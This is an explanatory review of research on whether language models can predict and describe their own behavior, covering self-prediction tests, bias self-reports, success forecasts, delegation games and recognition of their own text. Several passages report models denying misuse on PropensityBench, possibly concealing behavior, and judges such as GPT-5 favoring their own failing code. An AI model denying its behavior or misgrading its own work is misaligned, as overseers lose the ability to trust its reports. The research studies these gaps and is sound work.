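A model that can't describe its general tendencies might still be able to predict how it will respond to a particular prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests this with nine kinds of question. The prompts come from four public datasets covering school mathematics, Python programming, potentially harmful requests and social stereotypes. Many of the questions are about an edit to the prompt, such as an added hint.

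| Question to the model | Where the true answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | The most common answers to the original and edited prompts |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | The share of original–edited answer pairs that differ |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | The edit with the highest such share |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects it most? | Removing each part in turn |
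| Write an edit that would change your answer. | Running the edited prompt |
| What will your full output be? | Similarity to the real output |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | The share of correct answers |
| How likely is a certain feature to appear in your output? | The share of outputs that contain it |
| How confident did you say you were in this answer? | The confidence stated when solving the problem |

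The true answers come from the same model in separate conversations. To avoid rewarding a model for guessing its usual answer, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score b of a dummy predictor from the model's score s:

skill = s − b

The dummy predictor's answers are based on the distribution of the model's true answers, not on the individual prompt. It gives the most common answer to multiple-choice questions and the average for probabilities. For a predicted probability r and a true rate g, the score is 1 − (r − g)². Skill can range from −1 to 1, and zero means the model did no better than the dummy.

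The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of +0.147. Even this may be inflated, because a dummy predictor that ignores the prompt scores zero on the two questions that call for free text (writing an edit and predicting the full output), so any success on them counts as skill. Zeng and colleagues give results by question for three open models. Qwen3-8B averaged +0.108, but it scored +0.572 on writing an edit and +0.489 on predicting its output. Averages on the other seven questions work out to about −0.01 for Qwen3-8B, −0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B and −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all three did slightly worse than the dummy predictor on those questions. Part of the deficit comes from formatting, because answers that the scoring program couldn't read received the lowest score.

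Zeng and colleagues took only one response per prompt in the 18-model comparison, so the true answers are noisy for models that vary from run to run. When they collected more responses from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, its overall score barely changed. The examples they describe in detail are easier to interpret because they use five or ten responses.

In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. The edited prompt adds a note that Alex's "recorded weight is 497 lb", which would make the total 622. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. When asked in advance, all three models predicted that their answer would stay the same because they would rely on the stated relationship between the weights.

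Only Opus was therefore right, although all three models gave the same answer and much the same explanation. If Opus had been the only model tested, its answer could have passed for self-knowledge. Since the other two gave the same answer, it seems more like a general view of how a careful assistant should treat a contradictory note, which happened to match Opus's usual behavior.

In the second example, Zeng and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested, and separately asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in Python functions. Opus predicted 0.92, reasoning that `max()` was the usual way to keep track of the greatest depth. That may well be true of programmers in general, but only one of Opus's five programs called a listed function. The other four updated the maximum by hand, an alternative that Opus had mentioned and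 dismissed as less common. The score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. Five samples are few, but if the true rate had been 0.92, the chance of at most one program calling a listed function would have been about 1 in 5,000.

Opus made a similar mistake about a word problem whose last line was an instruction to give a number smaller than the correct one. It predicted that removing this instruction would affect its answer most, but it had not followed the instruction in any of the five runs. Removing the requirement to answer in hours changed every answer, usually from 1 to 60. Zeng and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate failure, so they don't show how common such errors are.

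### Which edit would change the answer

A model can change its answer by rewriting most of the prompt, so the high scores for writing an edit don't show that models know how small a change would be enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), tested whether they do. An edit that a model proposes to change its own answer is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation. For example, a model that rates a patient at high risk of heart disease might say it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110.

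The researchers used prediction tasks with two to four features, so they could run each model on every possible combination. In one task, the model predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, which gave 1,920 cases. This produced a complete map of where each model's answer changes. For an original case z, a proposed edit z′ and the nearest case z* that really changes the answer, they measured

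excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where d is a distance scaled so that 1 is the full span of the data. An excess of 0.16 means that the edit went past the nearest successful one by 16% of that span.

When asked for any edit that would change the prediction, the seven models nearly always succeeded, but they made large changes. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess of 0.42 on house prices. When it had to get a house above $1.5 million, it set every feature to its largest possible value in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest successful edit in more than 32% of cases on any task, with either instruction.

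A model can succeed at the first request with common knowledge, such as that bigger houses cost more. The second depends on the point at which this particular model's answer changes, and the models mostly failed at it. An earlier study, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), found weaker results even on the easier request. Models sometimes struggled to produce an edit, and their predictions on the edited inputs often disagreed with their reasoning.

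### Social bias and personality traits

Researchers can also check a model's behavior for bias case by case. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can run a model on the same case with and without a person's race or gender, which is impossible with a human decision-maker. Any consistent difference between the model's answers is bias in that decision.

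Models often reject stereotypes that appear in their other answers. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models a word-association test. For example, a model might have to match names typical of Black and white people with a good and a bad word. They then asked the models whether they agreed with plain statements of the corresponding stereotypes. The models showed strong stereotypes in the association test but only mild ones when asked directly. In the Llama family, alignment training (fine-tuning on how an assistant should behave) greatly reduced agreement with the statements but hardly affected the associations.

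The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The association test forces a choice between words, so a model picking at random would give the stereotyped pairing about 28% of the time, whereas in the second test a neutral answer counts as no stereotype. In the second test, the model also judges whether a statement is right rather than predicting what it will do, so it could reject a stereotype and still reproduce it without contradicting itself. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found a similar split with other methods. Eleven models favored marginalized groups in surveys that named the group, but showed the same biases as people in two less explicit tasks.

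DiscrimEval is closer to a real test of self-report, because Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict how its decisions would differ between applicants. When the models were given only a description, their predictions had a correlation of −0.11 with the measured differences. The correlation rose to +0.26 when they were given the exact items, and it was also +0.26 when they were asked about AI agents in general. The models do not seem to have been hiding their bias, since asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general barely changed the average prediction.

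Results are similar for morally neutral traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether models that describe themselves as more guarded than others, for example, also behave that way. The average correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings of behavior was 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, although human raters and an automated judge agreed well about which models were guarded (0.63). Self-described verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, but with 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.23 to +0.47. We would expect weak correlations like these if every model gave much the same self-description.

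Self-ratings are also a poor guide to where a single model's tendencies are strong. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of statements about four traits with their choices in scenarios based on those statements. Within individual models, ratings and choices were not consistently related, and for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with choices that showed less of the trait.

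### Ignorance, denial or poor questions

A model's self-report may be wrong because the model lacks the information, because training has taught it to deny certain behavior, or because the question was badly worded.

The wording of the questions explains little of the mismatch between models' self-descriptions and their behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated their questions, the models' predictions were stable, with a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95. Choosing the best settings for each model with hindsight would have raised the correlation for plain self-reports by only 0.07 on average. In most of the evaluations they checked, self-reports also failed to match behavior in new scenarios written from the same short descriptions, which suggests that the mismatch didn't arise because the models were considering different situations from the ones tested. Telling the models in full how their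 behavior would be measured did not help either. Zeng and colleagues reworded five of their tasks, which moved the average raw score by at most 0.02. Mayne and colleagues tried twenty versions of each request on Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced edits that were both small and successful. They also varied the income question in 50 ways, and 91% of the failed edits failed with every version, so a decision boundary that shifts with the wording does not explain most of the failures.

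Models do deny misbehavior in some evaluations. On PropensityBench, which tests for misuse, they always denied it when asked first-person questions. When Blandfort and Pawar instead asked in which of two situations the model was more likely to misuse a tool, the answers correlated with behavior at +0.21. The models therefore had some idea of which situations were riskier, although the question about AI agents in general produced a slightly higher correlation (+0.26). Denial increased when the question spelled out the behavior. On the exam with misleading points, a Gemini model's average prediction dropped from 75% to zero once the question explained that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. The model could have been concealing the behavior, or it may only then have understood the question.

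Blandfort and Pawar used the list experiment from survey research to let models answer without admitting to a sensitive behavior. The model reads a list of behaviors and says only how many of them it would do, and other runs use the same list without the sensitive item. The difference between the average counts gives a rate for that item that the model never had to state. This should have helped if denial were the main problem, but in the six smaller models the rates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10). Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time stopped one model's denials on PropensityBench, and its answers then reached a correlation of +0.47 with its behavior, but this did not work on the other models.

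Many of the errors also concern things a model has no obvious reason to hide, such as whether its code calls `max()` or how much more education would change an income prediction. On the pushback test, some models gave varied answers but rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. Ignorance explains these errors better than denial does. For harmful behavior, it is still unclear which explanation is right, because a model that consistently hides what it knows gives the same answers as one that sincerely believes a false description of itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest training a probe to predict a model's own rates from its activations while it answers, which would show whether the model has the information but doesn't report it.

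## Predicting success before attempting a task

Questions about misbehavior are complicated because training may teach a model to deny, for example, that it would blackmail someone. Questions about ability are less prone to this problem. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two that sound alike: whether an answer the model has already given is true, and whether the model will correctly answer a question it has not yet attempted.

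For the first, they had a model write an answer, put that answer into a new prompt, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True" rather than "False", which they called P(True). One prompt proposes James Monroe as the third president of the United States and lists five "brainstormed" answers, two of which are Thomas Jefferson. On short-answer tasks, models judged an answer better when they also saw several of their own attempts. But P(True) concerns a claim about the world, which a model can judge without knowing anything about itself. Whether Monroe was the third president, for example, doesn't depend on who suggested him.

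P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that were right. Their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. The same predictions also worked well for arithmetic (0.93), but much less well for Python functions (0.69) and school math problems (0.62). P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it was 18% without any source and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

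P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right:

| | Questions only A got right (650) | Questions only B got right (826) |
|---|---|---|
| A's average forecast | 46% | 41% |
| B's average forecast | 41% | 48% |

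Each model was about 6 points more confident on the questions it could answer. General difficulty can't explain this, because the two models' forecasts moved in opposite directions. But each model could have learned its strong topics from the training record, as an outsider could, so Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model on the other's record. Starting from B worked better than starting from A for predicting B (AUROC 0.87 against 0.85), but the starting model made no difference for predicting A. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) suggests that what such training teaches depends on the question. Trained forecasts followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely on more distant ones.

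### Forecasts without special training

Barkan and colleagues asked ordinary chat models to predict in words whether they would succeed at a task. In the first of three experiments, which used Python problems, they told each model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing it later would have severe consequences. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them.

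The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for models that can reason before answering. Otherwise, a model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report how the attempt went instead of predicting it.

Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Still, most Claude models discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

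A model that only has information about which tasks are hard for language models in general should still predict its own success better than chance. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models also have information specific to their own abilities. They asked 20 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They then compared the models in pairs to see whether a model that answered yes for a problem did better on it than a model that answered no.

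Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when differences in confidence and differences in performance always point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.037 on trivia questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values may overstate how well the models can predict their own success. For example, model A might solve 80% of problems and nearly always predict success, while model B solves 40% and often predicts failure. When their predictions differ, A will usually do better, even if neither model can tell which problems it will solve. When they compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

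On MATH, the signal came from pairs in which only one model was trained in reasoning. The reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant signal. This supports Barkan and colleagues' decision to switch reasoning off. It also means that a reasoning model's good forecasts on short tasks may just be reports of a finished attempt.

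Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and tested whether the share of yes answers predicted a model's success better than the average of all the models' single answers. The average predicted better in six of seven cases, and the seventh was nearly a tie. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.74 using the average and 0.63 using GPT-4o's own answers. As with dispositions, averaging removes errors specific to one model, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between pairs.

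The pairwise test uses yes-or-no answers, so it can't distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 95% sure. Models may also have information that doesn't appear in their answers, as Ashuach and colleagues' probes suggested for factual questions.

### What an overconfident forecast costs

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), nine models rated their confidence before and after reasoning about a question. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, and the pattern was clearer for the later one. But none of the models consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low. A model's forecast may therefore be useful without affecting what the model does.

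When the decision is whether to take on a task at all, models do seem to use their forecasts, which is a problem if the forecasts are too high. Suppose an agent earns a reward R for success and pays a penalty L for failure, and succeeds with probability p. Then

expected profit = pR − (1 − p)L

and the agent should accept the task only if p is greater than L / (R + L). With a reward of $1 and a penalty of $1, it should accept if its chance of success is above 50%.

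Say the agent puts its chance at 70%, but it really succeeds on 35% of such tasks:

- Profit it expects: 0.70 × $1 − 0.30 × $1 = +$0.40
- Profit it should expect: 0.35 × $1 − 0.65 × $1 = −$0.30

The agent should decline, because declining earns nothing while accepting loses money on average. If it accepts 100 such tasks, it loses about $30 while expecting to gain $40. Its decision to accept follows correctly from its estimated 70% chance of success, but that estimate is too high. If the penalty were $3, the threshold for accepting would be 75%, and the same overconfident agent would correctly decline. Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold falls between the true probability of success and the agent's estimate.

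In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with the same $1 reward and $1 penalty. They left the earlier contracts and their outcomes in the prompt. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so a model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract.

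GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. Most of this change came from greater caution, as it now turned down contracts at forecasts that a risk-neutral agent would have accepted. Its forecasts fell only a little, and its AUROC did not improve, which means it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, although they had failed on half the tasks.

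At a given level of accumulated profit, a single cutoff in a model's stated probability predicted nearly all of its choices to accept or decline. This is some evidence that the stated probabilities reflect whatever guides the model's decisions, and are not just words it produces when asked for a percentage.

The experiment is better evidence about models' decisions than about their self-knowledge. To give every model the same odds of success, Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore have earned the maximum just by judging which tasks are hard for language models in general.

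### Forecasts during longer work

An agent working on a software project may read files, edit them and run tests dozens of times before it finishes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Asking whether each step is correct makes little sense when many routes lead to a solution.

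Barkan and colleagues asked for this probability in their third experiment, which used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Ten models gave a new forecast after each tool call, with a limit of 70 calls. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. After submitting their work, only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures than they had been at the first step.

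The Sonnet models' discrimination between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail first improved, then fell below where it started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, then slowly on the tasks they would fail, which narrowed the gap. Two models from each company could reason freely in this experiment, because the tasks were too long to solve in hidden reasoning, but they did no better than the others. Liu and colleagues cite similar evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's performance while making its self-assessment worse.

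In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). In a variant of the last step, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

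| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The figures in parentheses are AUROCs. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate before the work is off by the same amount as the agent's in the payoff example. Gemini's estimate after the work was 77%, while its actual success rate was 22%. That was still an improvement on its earlier estimates, which averaged so close to 100% that they left almost no room to rank the tasks.

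All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimating agent from the difficulty of the task. On one task, which involved a browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix required an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

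Estimates of success made during the work mostly fell as it went on. Claude's went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. But estimates fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Stopping an agent when the estimate falls would therefore cut off good attempts along with bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its estimates got better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Barkan and colleagues saw the Sonnet models' estimates rise during the work instead. The setup may explain the difference, because the Sonnet models were rating their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents were reading records of another agent's work.

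Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three, by 13 to 15 points, at about twice the cost per task. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. A statistical correction of its original estimates would have produced better calibration. For the other two models, the drop was larger on bad patches (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). This would mean they got better at telling good patches from bad ones, but neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, a model doing an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that added a missing field to a search. A model told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the field again and gave 25% to the patch, which failed.

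The three models also largely shared this optimism. Before they started work, their estimates all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous forecasts were correct.

Early forecasts also do badly outside coding. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that the confidence agents state early in long web-search tasks is a poor predictor of failure. Their average confidence fell to 65% by the end of a run, which was closer to their actual success rate but still much too high.

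### Small models and a newer frontier model

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a frontier model with downloadable weights, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, before attempting the task. On the TBLite benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

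It would be easy to conclude that GLM-5.2 knows itself much better. But adding the gaps on TBLite to the models' single-attempt success rates gives a different picture:

| Model | Actual success | Gap | Implied average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |

The models' success rates differ by 31 points, but their estimates differ by only 9. Qwen3.5-9B is the most overconfident mainly because it gives roughly the same estimate as the others but fails more often. If every model always gave an estimate of about 80%, overconfidence would shrink as the models improved at the tasks, even if they gained no self-knowledge. This could also explain the falling overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude models, though it wouldn't explain an improvement in those models' discrimination.

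On a task about authentication for a web server, for instance, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance that they would succeed. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their forecasts differed on a task about registering a machine-learning model. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues picked these two tasks as illustrations, so the examples don't show which pattern is more common.

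### The Delegate Game

A percentage is easy to produce by imitation, since the training data contain many examples of people saying how sure they are. Researchers who study animals have never been able to ask for one. In some of their experiments, the animal can decline a trial, and if it declines mostly the trials it would have failed, it is probably responding to its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea in the Delegate Game, which works as follows:

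1. The model answers a set of difficult questions, and the experimenter records which answers are right.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt shows 50 other questions and whether a fictional teammate got each one right. From this the model can estimate how good the teammate is.
3. The model then sees questions from the first step, one at a time. For each, it can answer or pass the question to the teammate. Its goal is to make the team's total score as high as possible.
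4. The experimenter checks whether the model kept the questions it had answered correctly in the first step and passed on the ones it had got wrong.

A model could do well in this game without access to its own confidence. If long questions tend to be harder, a model that always delegates them will appear to know its limits. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations between the model's earlier success and its decision, adjusting for question length, the share of non-letter characters, and each dataset's labels, such as topic, answer type and human-rated difficulty. For models whose output token probabilities are available, Ackerman also adjusted for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

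Many of the 17 models still showed a significant relationship, but it was never stronger than 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

Earlier success is a rough guide to confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong or guess and be right. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's original answer:

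H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is high when the probability is spread across the options and low when it is concentrated on one. For a question with four options, it is 1.39 if the model gives each of them 25%, and about 0.17 if it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. After the same adjustments, the correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. The decision to delegate therefore reflects something related to the model's uncertainty about the answer. However, because the model chose its next token from both the possible answers and the option to delegate, it could have delegated just because no answer had a high enough probability, without assessing its confidence. When the model chose only between "answer" and "delegate" and gave its answer later, the effect was smaller but generally still there.

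Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they were associated with questions the model was more likely to get right. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, even though they were better than average at answering them.

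A model that used its confidence well could make the team more accurate than either player alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Part of the reason the others failed is a general reluctance or eagerness to delegate. OpenAI's models especially tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models hesitated to hand questions even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also changed their original answers on up to about 30% of the questions they kept, so their confidence during the game may have differed from their confidence in the first test.

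Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. In most cases, decisions in the Delegate Game were more closely related to entropy than these ratings were, and the ratings depended more on surface cues. When models instead chose between answering and passing, gaining one point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer, the results were broadly similar to those of the Delegate Game. But this setup left more room for judgments of general difficulty, because models didn't have to compare themselves with a teammate whose record they had just seen.

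The adjustments control for how difficult a question looks on the surface and how difficult the model thinks it is for people, but not for how difficult it is for other language models. This matters for privileged access because if a question is obscure in a way that makes most models uncertain, a model could pass it on for that reason. Moran and Whiting's pairwise comparison addresses this problem and found almost no evidence of privileged access, but it used yes-or-no statements. None of these studies applied the comparison to choices in the Delegate Game, so the two results don't contradict each other.

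### Facts and reasoning

Early results from the Delegate Game suggested that language models are better at judging which reasoning problems they can solve than which factual questions they can answer. In an interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, delegation raised accuracy above chance for eight of 11 models on scientific reasoning questions, but for only two on factual ones. One might expect the reverse, because people often feel that they know a fact before they can recall it.

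However, the two sets also differed in format, since the reasoning questions were multiple choice and the factual ones asked for a short answer. The follow-up experiment therefore added a short-answer version of the reasoning questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. Several models that had failed on factual questions succeeded when they could see the options, and models did considerably worse on reasoning questions without them, which suggests that format mattered more than subject.

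The format effect also came mostly from factors other than self-knowledge, because gains in accuracy depend on how readily a model delegates and whether it changes its answers during the game. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, delegated too many factual questions, while GPT-4o delegated too few. Measured only by whether they kept the questions they had originally answered correctly, most models did better than chance on all four sets. After adding more models and adjusting for surface cues, Ackerman found no significant difference in how well models judged their own ability on factual and reasoning questions, or between the two formats.

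### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second test examines whether a model knows what it will say, which is different from knowing that it can answer. It is loosely equivalent to other animal experiments, which test whether an animal prepares for something it will need later, for example by choosing a tool. Such preparation seems to require the animal to anticipate its own behavior. In Ackerman's test, the model sees a multiple-choice or short-answer question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

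Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. If a model changes a share n of its answers in the neutral version and a share g in the real game, its score is

(g − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. The best models scored about 0.5.

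A model could also reach a high score without anticipating its answer, and Ackerman tested three ways of doing so on the multiple-choice questions. Models did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong, which they would not have done by choosing at random. Most models switched most often to their original second choice, which they would rarely have done if they were picking options that seemed implausible. The third way, making choices noisier, would raise the entropy of a model's answers. Entropy rose for some models, including Grok 3, but not for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Those three were the only models whose scores the alternatives failed to explain on both sets of questions.

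Their success still doesn't look much like deliberate avoidance of a foreseen answer. If models could foresee their answers, they should find it easiest to avoid the ones they are certain they will give, but in Ackerman's data they were more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about. A simpler process would fit this pattern. The message that the earlier answer was wrong might weaken whichever answer is currently leading, so that a close second choice overtakes it but a strong favorite stays ahead. This process would still use the model's own answer as it forms, but the model would not need to represent that answer as something it was about to say.

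The two abilities can be separate, as they were in Grok 3. When it passed a short-answer question to its teammate in the Delegate Game, it sometimes added what it would have answered, and this often matched its original answer. But on the same sets of questions in the Second Chance Game, it avoided its original answers no more often than it did with the neutral prompt.

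## Recognizing their own text

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text by people or other models. People can often remember writing something, but a model in a new conversation has only the text to go on. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) piloted a recognition task on people, who scored 100%. Results for models range from chance to well above it, partly because researchers have asked the question in different ways.

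### Four test formats

| Task for the model | Score from guessing | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two texts it wrote | 50% | Differences in length or quality |
| Say whether it wrote a single text | Depends on the mix of texts | Reluctance or eagerness to say yes |
| Name the author from a list of ten models | 10% | Beliefs about the models on the list |
| Find its own answer to a "security question" written by a model | 50% with two answers | A preference for the best answer |

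Suppose a model is asked whether it wrote a text, and it gives "yes" a probability of 20% for each of its own texts and 10% for each text by someone else. If it uses the same signal to choose between two texts, it will pick its own from every pair. But when it is asked about the texts one at a time, its more likely answer will be "no" every time. A model can therefore fail the yes-or-no test even when it can tell the texts apart, because that test also requires a suitable threshold for answering "yes".

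Asking a model to pick its own text from a pair has a weakness: any consistent difference between the two texts can help it choose, including differences that have little to do with knowing its own writing.

### Recognition and self-preference in 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognize their own text better than chance without special training. They were studying self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. When they fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly in line with the models' ability to recognize their own text.

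A judge's preference for its own text does not by itself show that it recognizes the text, because judges also respond to being told who wrote it. A post about the research, also titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reports that swapping the author labels on a set of news summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the displayed label affected scores among outputs matched for quality, while the real source did not.

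Some measured self-preference may not be favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the effect to judges' uncertainty. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) still found the bias under better controls, using programming tests with objectively correct results. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. In a separate comparison of judging methods, self-preference was strongest when judges compared two outputs directly. That would make sense if recognition contributes to the bias, since judges can recognize their own text more easily when they see it beside another model's.

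Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that ten models did not consistently recognize their own answers. They based their test on the security questions a bank might use to check a customer's identity. The models wrote questions whose answers should help them recognize themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing the purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. One question asked for an invented entity with three powers. It has no correct answer, but a model that knew its own habits could perhaps tell which entity it would have invented.

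When Davidson and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 which of two answers they had written, both models mostly picked Opus's. Opus chose its own answer 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own only 30% of the time, so Opus's score alone doesn't show that it recognized its own text. In general, both weaker and stronger models tended to choose the stronger model's answer. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

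Some models exceeded 90% accuracy on particular questions. Their answers to those questions often contained giveaways such as a refusal, a stock opening or unusual formatting. Models did no better on questions they had written than on other models' questions, so they showed no sign of being able to predict what would identify them.

### How always answering "no" scores 90%

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, of which it had written only a tenth. With this mix, accuracy is a misleading measure. Here are two strategies that involve no recognition, and an invented model that has some:

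| Strategy | Own texts claimed (of 100) | Others' texts claimed (of 900) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 18% |
| Imperfect recognition | 60 | 150 | 81% | 39% |

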